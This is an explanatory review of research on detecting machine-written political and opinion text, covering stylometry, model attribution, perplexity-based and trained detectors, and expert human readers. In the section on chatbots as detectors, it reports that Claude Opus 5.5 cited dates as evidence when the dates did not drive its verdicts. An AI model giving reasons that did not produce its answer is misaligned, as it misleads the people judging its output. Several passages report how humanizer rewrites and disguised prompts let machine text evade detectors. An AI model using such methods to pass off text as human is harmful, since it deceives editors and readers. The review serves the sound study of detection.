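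Two further tests show how much the method depends on its training data. When GPT-4 was left out of training, the program recognised only 88% of GPT-4's texts as machine-written, compared with about 99% of new texts from models it had trained on. The researchers also trained it on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents from another collection, then tested it on reviews and news. The two feature sets scored 0.48 and 0.54 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5, while a simple baseline scored 0.66. A stylometric detector for op-eds would therefore need training on op-eds, and retraining as new models appeared.

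### Imitations of Trump and Obama

Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, tested political text written to imitate particular politicians. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote 3,000 tweets in the style of Donald Trump and 3,000 in the style of Barack Obama, about economics or healthcare. The one-sentence prompt asked for a tweet "exclusively in the style of" the politician and gave no examples. Alsadhan compared the results with 3,000 real tweets for each man. The tweets averaged 15 to 19 words, counting punctuation marks as words.

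One classifier used only eight numbers per tweet. Three were readability scores, based on features such as word and sentence length. Four were scores for emotional tone, analytical thinking, confidence and authenticity from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. The last was perplexity, which measures how unlikely the wording is according to a language model, in this case the much older GPT-2.

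This classifier was right 84% of the time on GPT-4o's imitations of Obama and 96% on Claude's imitations of Trump, with the other four combinations in between. BERT, a neural network that works from the words themselves, was right about 95–97% of the time. Perplexity was the most important of the eight numbers in five of the six combinations. Obama's real tweets had a median perplexity of 64, while the imitations had medians between 18 and 28, so their wording was far more predictable. Tone also mattered, since the imitations of Obama were much too cheerful, with median scores of 78 to 97 compared with 20 for the real tweets. Readability contributed little because the imitations were close to the real tweets on that measure.

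These accuracies probably overstate how well the method works. By Alsadhan's totals, the real Trump tweets contained about 5,000 different words, while Gemini's 3,000 imitations contained only about 600. Many of the imitations must therefore have closely resembled one another, and the classifiers were trained on some of them before being tested on the rest. Someone who generates five tweets, picks the best and edits it would leave less evidence. Even in these favourable conditions, the eight-number classifier labelled about 18% of Obama's real tweets as machine-written when distinguishing them from GPT-4o's. Because staff wrote some of the real Trump tweets, the test also does not strictly compare the imitations with Trump's own prose.

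More detailed prompts might have produced better imitations, but *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that prompting only marginally reduced some of the differences between ChatGPT and human writers.

Few other tests use political writing, and Suvanto and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that tried to detect machine-written parliamentary text. Their detector, a form of stylometry, rarely flagged whole statements from before ChatGPT. To make the training examples unusually realistic, they had a model summarise genuine statements, then had the same model or another one write a new statement from each summary, much as an aide might start from a list of key points. The low false-positive rate suggests that stylometry can keep false positives very rare when the training and test texts belong to one narrow genre. The detector's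 miss rate in practice is unknown because recent statements aren't labelled as human-written or machine-written.

*Echoes of Automation* (2025) compares the style of human and machine-written opinion articles in major, local and college newspapers. But it used AI-text detectors to classify the articles, so the differences may partly reflect the features those detectors rely on. None of these studies tested stylometry on full-length op-eds whose authorship was known.

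### Which model wrote it?

A chatbot's unedited answer can be traced to the right model with high accuracy if the candidates are few and known. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a neural classifier that was 97.1% accurate at identifying which of five chat systems had written a text, where guessing would give 20%. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) lists the accuracy of simpler methods on the same task. Counts of words and word pairs gave 85.5%, and formatting such as headings and bold type gave 73.1%, although a newspaper would remove most of that formatting. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the words in each text were shuffled, so much of the evidence is in a model's choice of words rather than their order.

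Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, tested one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They identified the right model 61% of the time from vocabulary and grammar statistics alone and 81% of the time from all the types of evidence together, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Two Llama models were much harder to tell apart, with 61–72% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. Style is therefore better evidence of a model's family than of its exact version.

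Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of request. A classifier trained on other sets of prompts was right 95% of the time when the prompt asked for an argument or advice, but only 36% of the time when it asked the model to rewrite an existing text, probably because the original text fixes most of the content and structure. There were only 40 prompts of each kind, but the gap is too large to be chance. An investigator might therefore be able to trace a column that a chatbot wrote from scratch, but probably not one like Hausmann's in the Financial Times, where AI condensed a longer draft. Rewriting also hides the contributor's own style, so such a column can be hard to attribute to any person or model.

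*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) is a rare test on political subjects, although the texts were analyses, not persuasion. Four commercial models assessed claims, for example that a $20 minimum wage would reduce poverty without significant job losses. A small neural network then sorted assessments of 24 new claims into Claude, GPT, Gemini, Mistral or "unknown", and scored 0.978 out of 1. But the models all had the same instructions and ran at a setting that makes their wording less random. People who use chatbots for politics give them varied instructions, which would make the task harder.

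The "unknown" texts came from only two other models, so Dietrich's result is weak evidence of how the network would classify texts from a model nobody had anticipated. The classifiers in the other studies had no "unknown" category, so they share the weakness of Burrows' Delta and would assign a text from an unlisted model to a listed one.

### Honest and dishonest uses of the same model

Knowing that a model wrote a letter does not settle whether the letter is honest. Earlier research found that people's style changes when they lie, which raised hopes that stylometry could also catch machine-written fake news. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed why it might not.

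One study used Grover, a system built to write news articles and to detect machine-written ones. After training on examples, the detector distinguished human articles from wholly machine-written ones with 94% accuracy. It did just as well when a model had added only one sentence to a human article.

The researchers then had Grover's text generator answer questions about CNN stories, and labeled each answer true or false by hand. The same model wrote both kinds of answer, but an honest user would publish only the true ones and a dishonest user only the false ones. The detector classified 71% of the answers correctly, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from length, because the false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy was 62%. A volunteer who could look up the facts did clearly better than both the detector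 and a second volunteer who had only the text.

In another experiment, the researchers reversed statements in New York Times articles by adding or deleting words such as "not". When an article had two such changes, the detector was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

Those models are obsolete, and a current chatbot might write differently when somebody openly asks it to lie. But for political persuasion the argument doesn't depend on the model, because a deceiver doesn't have to ask for anything false. A resident who opposes a new road can ask a chatbot for a letter against it, and so can a contractor paid to pose as twenty residents. The letters could make the same true points in the same style. The only false part would be the signatures on the contractor's letters, which the contractor can add by hand.

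Machine style also becomes weaker evidence of deception as more people use AI for ordinary writing. By early 2026 it had become common in written statements to the UK Parliament, so an investigator who treated it as a sign of deception there would accuse many ministers' offices that had used AI only to save time.

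## How do AI-text detectors work, and how often are they right?

A user pastes text into an AI-text detector and gets back a score or a label, without having to supply the list of features and the writing samples that stylometry needs. Detectors have two main designs. The older one measures how predictable the text is to a language model. The other, which Pangram and GPTZero both now use, trains a neural network on examples of human and machine writing.

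### Measuring predictability

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one, usually a likely one. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A detector can run the same model over a text that already exists and record the probability of each word that actually came next. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number. For a text of L words:

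log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ L) × the sum of log P(word, given the words before it)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

In an invented example, a text continues "The minister will" with "raise taxes soon", and a language model gives those three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4, so the words were about as predictable as picks from four equally likely options. If the last word is "grudgingly" instead of "soon", with a probability of 1/512, the perplexity rises to 16.

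Machine text tends to have low perplexity, as the imitations of Obama's tweets did, but some human text does too. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, note that perplexity-based detectors misclassify the Declaration of Independence because models have it in their training data and predict it easily. Simple wording also lowers perplexity, which is one suspected reason early detectors often flagged essays by non-native English writers.

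An unusual request can cause the opposite mistake, in which a detector labels machine text as human. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, had GPT-4 write a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "black holes" are predictable given that request, but a detector is given only the answer, where they are a very unlikely pair. The passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector that relied on perplexity alone would have labelled it human.

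Their own detector, Binoculars, corrects for the subject by using two closely related models. The first step is to compute the text's log-perplexity as above. The second is to compute the log-cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. At each position in the text, the program takes one model's whole list of possible next words, works out how improbable each is according to the other model, and averages the results, giving likelier words more weight. It then averages over all positions. The score is the ratio of the two:

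Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

The denominator is roughly the surprise expected if a machine had continued the text at each point. The capybara passage scored 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. Its wording was odd, but less odd than a machine's typical choices would have been in such an unusual context. Low scores indicate machine text, and 0.73 was well below the threshold of 0.901.

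Binoculars needs no training examples, and in the original tests on news, fiction and student essays it caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging only 0.01% of human ones. It did much worse in a later test. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 rewrite abstracts of scientific papers. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts, Binoculars and three other free detectors missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites. One likely reason is that these detectors compute their scores with old models, whose predictions no longer resemble what current chatbots write.

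### Learning from labelled examples

The second design is a classifier. Its developers collect texts they know were written by humans or by machines, then train a neural network by adjusting its weights until its scores separate the two groups. If the machine texts are shorter than the human ones or cover different subjects, the network can learn to recognise length or subject instead of authorship.

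Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram's maker, describe how they tried to prevent this. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. For each one they used in training, a language model wrote a "synthetic mirror", a text of similar length on the same topic. After around 40,000 examples per genre, adding more random pairs stopped helping because the network already classified most of them correctly.

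They then ran the partly trained network on the rest of the human documents and collected up to 10,000 per genre that it wrongly flagged. They had models write mirrors of these, added both sets to the training data and retrained the network, repeating the cycle as long as the results improved. Without the mirrors, the network could learn to pass any text that resembled the wrongly flagged ones. With a similar machine text beside each human one, it has to learn what still distinguishes them. By the company's own figures, the false-positive rate on human documents kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02% overall, and from 0.55% to 0.001% for news.

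GPTZero's first version relied on perplexity and how much it varied across a text. The company's technical paper, *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), describes the current version as a trained classifier that sorts documents into human, AI and mixed, and also scores each sentence. With only two categories, a score of 50% could mean either that a machine certainly wrote half the text or that there is an even chance it wrote all of it. The mixed category is meant to separate these cases.

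The results of both designs are harder to check than those of Mosteller and Wallace's stylometry. Anyone who doubts that Madison wrote a *Federalist* paper can count its uses of "upon". A trained classifier learns its own features and stores them as a very large number of weights that have no individual meaning, and GPTZero keeps even the network's structure secret. Its Deep Scan function highlights the sentences that most affect the verdict, but it doesn't show an accused writer what was machine-like about them or how often human writers do the same thing.

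### Jabarian and Imas's comparison

Figures from a detector's maker need an outside check, which Jabarian and Imas provided in 2025. They declared no financial or personal conflicts of interest. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then each wrote 1,992 matching passages, 7,968 in total.

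The study tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero) and a free one based on RoBERTa, which OpenAI had trained to recognise text from its old model GPT-2. The table gives the range of error rates across genres. For misses, the range also covers the different models that generated the text.

| Detector and error | Long (novels, résumés) | Medium (news, blogs) | Short (reviews) |
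|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, false positives | 0% | 0–0.1% | 0.5–0.8% |
| Pangram, misses | 0% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Originality.ai, false positives | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.3% | 1.7–2.2% |
| Originality.ai, misses | 0–0.6% | 0–2.1% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero, false positives | 0–0.5% | 0.5–1% | 1–2.4% |
| GPTZero, misses | 0–3.2% | 0–4.5% | 0.5–7% |
| RoBERTa, false positives | 53–69% | 65–78% | 31–52% |
| RoBERTa, misses | 0.5–22% | 6–29% | 17–51% |

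These rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they tested on. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and an ordinary user would not know to change it. With the same threshold of 0.5 throughout, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed 1.3–2.7% of the machine-generated ones, depending on the model. Originality.ai flagged 0.1% of human passages, but it missed from 2.7% of Gemini's passages to 37% of Claude Opus 4's.

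The researchers also ran all the machine passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites machine text to evade detectors. Pangram missed none of the rewritten novels and résumés and at most 5% in any other genre. Originality.ai missed 2–21% and GPTZero 26–77%. The test used only one humanizer, on its default setting. Epoch AI found in 2026 that all three commercial detectors missed at least a tenth of passages written to imitate a style.

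An institution that caps false positives can also compare detectors by how much machine text each one misses while staying within the cap. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of any model's passages, and Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%. GPTZero missed everything, although it did reasonably well in the table. It gave about 14 human passages such extreme scores that its false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold the researchers tried, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed no more than 2.9%.

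### The dispute over rankings

GPTZero objected that the researchers had used the average of its sentence scores, when only its document-level result should decide whether a text is machine-written. When the company reran the test on the same passages, GPTZero flagged one human passage as machine-written and missed 52 machine-written ones, compared with one false flag and 85 misses for Pangram.

The objection is probably right about the number, and reading the wrong one may explain the strange result under the 0.5% cap. But the rerun also used a GPTZero model from December 2025, newer than the original study, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from reading the correct number. The gap between the two companies is 33 passages out of 7,968.

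The makers' other tests also favour their own products. In Emi and Spero's 2024 comparison, Pangram was 99% accurate, while GPTZero missed 10% of machine texts and Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Adam and colleagues tested detectors on texts from GPT-5.2 and other models of its generation. They report that only GPTZero caught over 97% of machine texts while wrongly flagging less than 1% of human texts in all five genres, and that Pangram and Originality.ai sometimes caught fewer than 90% of machine texts.

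Researchers outside the detector companies have mostly ranked Pangram first or found no difference between it and its competitors. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave Pangram 0.982 on an overall quality score, ahead of GPTZero at 0.909 and Originality.ai at 0.897. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero each classified 200 human and 200 machine texts without a mistake. A sample of 200 human texts is too small to show whether one detector is better, since a detector that wrongly flags one human text in 100 would still have about a 13% chance of flagging none of them.

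### Why fifty words are too few

Jabarian and Imas analyzed passages of under 50 words separately. Originality.ai returned no score for some of them. Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of the human-written passages, depending on genre, and GPTZero up to 3.3%. On machine-written Amazon reviews of this length, Pangram missed at most 1.5% and GPTZero up to 13%.

The worst results were for short news passages by Claude Opus 4, of which Pangram missed 22% and GPTZero 44%. These figures are weak evidence because the test apparently included only nine such passages per model, as every miss rate for short news is a multiple of one-ninth. Other results may overstate the detectors' accuracy, since some of the machine texts may have been too easy to identify. One of the short ones printed in the paper is a chatbot's refusal to write a joke about people with dwarfism, which most readers would recognize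 as machine-written.

Short passages are hard to classify because an average over few words is noisy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that log-perplexity averages 2.0 in machine text and 2.5 in human text, and that individual words vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2. The random error in a text's average shrinks with the square root of its length. For a 750-word op-ed it is 2 ÷ √750, or about 0.07, which is small compared with the gap of 0.5. A threshold of 2.25 would misclassify about one op-ed in 3,000. For a 30-word comment the random error is five times larger, about 0.37, and the same threshold would misclassify a quarter of the comments.

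Words in real text are not independent, and a trained classifier uses better clues than perplexity, so actual error rates differ. But no detector can avoid errors entirely, because some short comments contain no evidence of whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. Either could write "Vote them all out", for example.

For political comments, the errors also add up because there are so many comments. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 comments under a video are machine-written, and a detector has false-positive and false-negative rates of 2% each, which is about what Pangram achieved on short reviews. It would flag 490 machine comments and 190 human ones, so 28% of the flags would be wrong. A platform could do better by judging an account's comments together, since 25 comments of 30 words contain as much text as an op-ed, but this helps only if the same person or model wrote most of them.

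### New models and unfamiliar genres

Independent tests in 2026 found similarly low false-positive rates for Pangram on older text. Nakajima and Mizuno found one false positive among 5,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found two among 20,100 web pages from a control period. These rates, about 0.02% and 0.01%, are similar to those the company reports.

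The false positive rate depends on which labels count as an accusation. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays written before ChatGPT. Both detectors very rarely labelled these essays "AI", but false positives became much more common when "mixed" labels also counted. The audit of newspaper opinion pages therefore has stronger evidence of AI use for the ten essays that Pangram labelled AI-written than for the 40 it labelled partly AI-written.

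The share of AI text that Pangram misses varies far more. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, each model reduced an abstract to a list of key points and then wrote a new abstract from the list. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. Pangram has since replaced the version they tested.

Tests of the researchers' own detectors suggest why. The researchers trained classifiers on rewrites by a company's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by its next one. The classifiers caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of 20 new models, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. A detector can therefore work well through several releases and then fail suddenly on the next. Its treatment of human text would not change, so its users would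 see no increase in complaints.

Running more detectors can catch more machine-generated text, but it can also wrongly flag more human writing. When the researchers ran 23 classifiers, one for each model, and accepted a flag from any of them, they caught nearly all the rewrites. But together the classifiers also flagged 12% of human abstracts, compared with only 1% for each classifier alone.

Accuracy also depends on genre and language. Pangram detected only 32% of machine-written mathematical proofs in *SnapJudge* (2026), and 71% of the non-English machine texts in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The company's own 2024 tests, on different texts, found at least 98% accuracy in seven languages other than English. So Pangram's "fully AI-written" label on a long English text is strong evidence that a model wrote it, but a "human" label is much weaker evidence that no model was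 involved.

### Chatbots as detectors

General-purpose models used to be poor at recognising machine text, but Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* that these models now match specialised detectors. They gave each model a text and a fixed prompt, with no web access or examples. On tens of thousands of documents from 24 public collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the specialised detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. One member of the team works for Pangram's maker, so the figures for Pangram are not fully independent.

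Unlike Pangram, the chatbots can give reasons for their verdicts and quote supporting passages, so an accused writer has something specific to answer. But the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict. In about a tenth of its explanations for human-written texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it predated language models. Yet when the researchers replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026, its verdicts hardly changed.

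Detection was less accurate on edited text. When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, detected the AI's contribution 81% of the time. Some of these edits were tiny, and the researchers did not score Pangram on them because it is designed to ignore light editing. An editor whose paper bans any AI rewriting would need a stricter definition than Pangram's and would have to accept more misses.

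With small changes to the prompt, the same chatbots can also help answer the other attribution questions. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of stories, news articles and op-eds written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For eight other developers, no chatbot was right more than 35% of the time, and texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 were usually attributed to Claude.

Fable 5.2 could often name human writers without a list of candidates, which classical stylometry cannot do. It gave the right username for 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Success depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Opus 5.5 failed to identify the writer of any of 91 stories by unknown authors. The method could therefore expose a prolific columnist who ghostwrites a senator's op-ed, but probably not an aide who has never published anything.

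## Can human readers recognise machine-written opinion?

The two editors at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette relied on "gut" to detect machine-written text. Most readers' intuition is about as accurate as chance, but a few people are as accurate as the best software.

### Untrained readers

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark et al., 2021), written before ChatGPT existed, found that people distinguished human text from machine text at close to chance. In 2022, Kreps, McCain and Brundage reported that readers found machine-written political text as credible as journalists' work. Part of the explanation, according to *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), is that readers took first-person pronouns, contractions and family topics as signs of a human writer, although models use all three. According to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI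 institute, Hancock's team suggested giving AI a recognisable "accent" so that people would not have to guess.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) also found no significant difference between the scores people gave to human and machine text, but it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The study collected 2,318 ratings of news fragments from 1,054 people, and models wrote about 98% of the fragments. If participants saw all fragments equally often, only about 46 ratings were of human writing, which is too few to reveal a modest difference. The published figures also conflict, because each participant reportedly rated at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 ratings.

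### Five people who could tell

The best evidence that some readers do much better comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid freelancers, all native English speakers, to judge 300 non-fiction articles of under about 1,000 words, in five rounds of 60. Half of each round came from American publications such as The New York Times and National Geographic. A model wrote a counterpart to each of these articles with the same title, subtitle and approximate length, so readers could not use the topic to tell human from machine. The readers did not see the titles or know that the articles came in pairs. They labelled each article human or machine, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted clues and explained their decision in a paragraph, but were not told which answers were right.

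Five people read the first round, in which GPT-4o wrote the machine articles. The four who had never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, though their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. In the hypothetical inbox of 80 human and 20 machine essays, readers with those error rates would flag about 11 machine essays and 41 human ones, so roughly four in five flagged essays would be human-written.

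The fifth person, who edited machine-written text every day, classified the articles almost perfectly. The researchers therefore recruited ten more people who often used models and had worked as writers or editors, and tested them on five articles that had fooled most of the first group. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the full first round. These four and the original high scorer became the "experts".

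The paper's title is overstated. Six of eleven people with the right background failed to qualify, although the five screening articles were unusually hard. Writing often with a model may help a person recognise its prose, but an editor can't assume that every heavy user of ChatGPT can do this.

The five experts then read the other four rounds. In the third, GPT-4o had paraphrased its articles sentence by sentence. The fourth used o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model that reasoned at length before answering. For the fifth, the researchers compiled the experts' own clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that avoided those clues. The table shows the share of machine articles that readers and detectors caught in each round, and the share of human articles they wrongly flagged overall. Each round had 30 machine articles, so one article changes the share caught by 3.3 percentage points.

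| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Expert 4 alone | 90% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Expert 3 alone | 86.7% | 100% | 93.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 2% |
| Pangram, standard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 2% |
| Pangram, trained on disguised text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
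| GPTZero | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93.3% | 60% | 73.3% | 6.7% | 1.3% |

By majority vote, the experts misjudged one article of 300. Excluding the first round, which helped to select them, gives a fairer count of one error in 240, still a remarkable result. The better version of Pangram made five mistakes in 300. That difference is too small to show that people beat the best detector, but the experts clearly beat GPTZero and Binoculars on disguised text. The panel mislabelled none of the human articles, but there were only 150 of them, so its true false-positive rate could still be about 2%.

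Individual experts were much less reliable than the panel. Expert 3 caught five of the 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the disguised articles. Expert 2, who had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same round. Expert 1 caught 90% of the disguised articles but wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles shown with them. A newspaper that relied on one of these experts might have falsely accused almost a third of its honest contributors or missed every disguised article.

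Voting helped because the experts tended to make different mistakes. On average, each was right about 91% of the time. If five people are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong on fewer than one text in 100. Voting does little for people who are nearly guessing. The non-experts were right about 52.5% of the time, and a majority of five such readers, again with independent errors, would be right about 55% of the time.

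### Useful and misleading cues

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the experts' explanations by the clues they mentioned. Vocabulary appeared in 53% of explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. The experts knew words that models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also noticed "not only … but also" constructions, lists of exactly three items, and cheerful endings that summed everything up.

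Each expert specialised in different clues. One noticed invented names, and the name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another checked whether quotations sounded like speech. The familiar signs were rarer in o1-pro's articles, so the experts looked harder for signs of human writing, such as repeated use of "says" where a model would vary the verb.

The non-experts often looked at the same aspects of the text as the experts but drew the wrong conclusions. They suspected any unusual or "fancy" word, while the experts knew which words to suspect. They expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true. They also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, so they mistook the work of many human journalists for AI writing.

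Experts also misjudged some cues. Expert 3 treated contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of human writing, but o1-pro used them often. Jakesch and colleagues had found a similar mistake in ordinary readers. When experts mistook human writing for a machine's, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word such as "delve".

Opinion writing probably offers fewer clues than these articles did. A guest essay may quote nobody, so a reader can't judge whether the quotations sound real, and many human columnists end with a hopeful summary. The clues also go out of date. All three models are now obsolete, and Expert 2's trouble with Claude suggests that knowing one model's habits only partly prepares a reader for another's.

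### Tweets, op-eds and political paragraphs

People, like software, have difficulty identifying short machine-written political posts. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) asked 250 online workers to classify tweets about subjects such as abortion, Brexit and climate change as human- or machine-written. The workers were right 61.2% of the time when the machine tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o, and 53.9% when they came from a version the researchers had trained further on real tweets. Readers of the Columbia Journalism Review did no better with professional news writing, averaging about 60% across nearly 1,500 responses to a quiz on the opening lines of five news stories.

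In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, the political commentator Hanania describes an informal test using two short op-eds he wrote. He had Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT each write an imitation of both, then asked followers to pick the genuine version from the three, which random guessing would get right 33% of the time. Of 613 people, 67% identified the genuine essay on a Senate candidate in Maine. Of 592 people, only 47% identified the genuine essay on housing policy, while 38% chose Claude's version.

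These readers had advantages that an editor lacks with a new contributor. They knew that exactly one version was human, and many knew Hanania's other work. But knowing his work made little difference, and it could mislead. Claude's housing essay mentioned El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, and of the 32 people who brought up Bukele or the country when explaining their choice, 22 were wrong. They had recognised an opinion that Hanania might plausibly express, but the model could produce it as easily as he could. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the experiment by Russell and colleagues. On the Maine essay, 81% of the people who had been surest of their ability were right, compared with 48% of those who had no confidence in it. Pangram classified all six texts correctly.

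Readers asked to pick the human-written text will pick one even when both are partly machine-written. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces about remote work with the help of a chatbot, and warned half of them that a detector would scan the result. Another 251 people then chose which of two pieces was "written by a human", without knowing that both writers had used AI. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. The warning may have made people write a little differently, but with only 21 writers, one or two of them could account for the gap.

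In everyday reading, nobody asks people whether a machine wrote the text, and most don't wonder about it themselves. The University of Michigan describes two experiments in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated personal messages, such as an emailed apology. Most did not consider that AI might have written them, including people who used it for their own writing. Laboratory accuracy therefore probably overstates how often readers notice machine text in a newspaper or a feed.

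Readers do respond to the style, though. In an experiment reported by Stanford University (2025), people who read political appeals without knowing who wrote them credited the human ones with storytelling and personal experience, and the machine ones with logic and clearly presented facts. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had about 10,000 British readers rate political paragraphs that the same writers had produced with and without AI. The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem better educated, more confident and more likely to be native English speakers. In a later game, readers entrusted more real money to the AI-assisted writers. Readers who don't suspect AI can therefore notice the same qualities that an expert would flag as signs of machine writing, but take them as signs of a competent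 person.

### Whom do partisans accuse?

Readers' politics affect which accounts they suspect of being bots (automated accounts). Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023), in *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, asked 491 Americans to rate tweets from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Republicans gave liberal tweets an average of 3.69, while Democrats gave the same tweets 3.17. Democrats rated conservative tweets higher than Republicans did, at 4.39 compared with 3.82.

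A second experiment used tweets from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in American political debate in 2016, alongside tweets from ordinary users. Participants rated the Russian tweets as more bot-like (4.26 compared with 3.29), so they could partly tell the two apart. But the partisan bias was just as strong for the ordinary users' tweets as for the Russian ones. The researchers classed the agency's tweets as bot output, although the agency paid people to write posts. Participants may therefore have been recognising deception more than automation.

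Other studies of bots also found that politics interferes with judgment. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Partisan Political Bots*, tested 656 people and found that conservative profiles were more confusing to classify. *Not our kind of crowd!* reports that partisanship distorts American users' ability to identify bots and their willingness to interact with them.

Evidence about language-model text is more limited. Loth and colleagues found no significant link between political extremity and accuracy, and Hanania found no consistent effect of ideology. Neither result contradicts the bot studies, because two readers could each be right 60% of the time while one wrongly accuses mostly conservatives and the other mostly liberals.

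People can also accuse someone of being a bot to avoid an argument. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a large study of bot accusations on Twitter, raises the concern that people dismiss human opinions as "bot chatter". In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues showed students in Vermont a short conversation in which one person remarks "this feels very chatgpt". Some students read the remark as a rebuke for the other person's stance or behaviour, not as a claim about how the text was produced.

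### Crowds and editors

Morgenstern and colleagues also examined 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing AI text. Half the tags came with a reason. In these, the editors associated AI writing with enthusiasm and promotional language, whereas the students had associated it with neutrality and a lack of emotion. The researchers argue that people often react to writing that doesn't fit its setting. On an opinion page, readers could suspect a civil servant's dry, orderly essay of being AI-written because the columns around it are angrier. The researchers did not check whether the tags were correct.

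A crowd's verdict may also reflect fewer independent judgments than it seems to. Three editors placed about 70% of the Wikipedia tags. Under a suspected op-ed, each new commenter can see the earlier accusations, so a hundred people who agree may be repeating one person's mistake. The experts in Russell and colleagues' experiment voted separately, which was a large part of their strength. But discussion also spreads useful clues. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) makes this case for a Reddit forum where users examine suspected AI media together, though not for political text. Readers' suspicions are also sometimes right. According to Albergotti, the Financial Times added its note to Hausmann's column after readers asked whether AI was involved.

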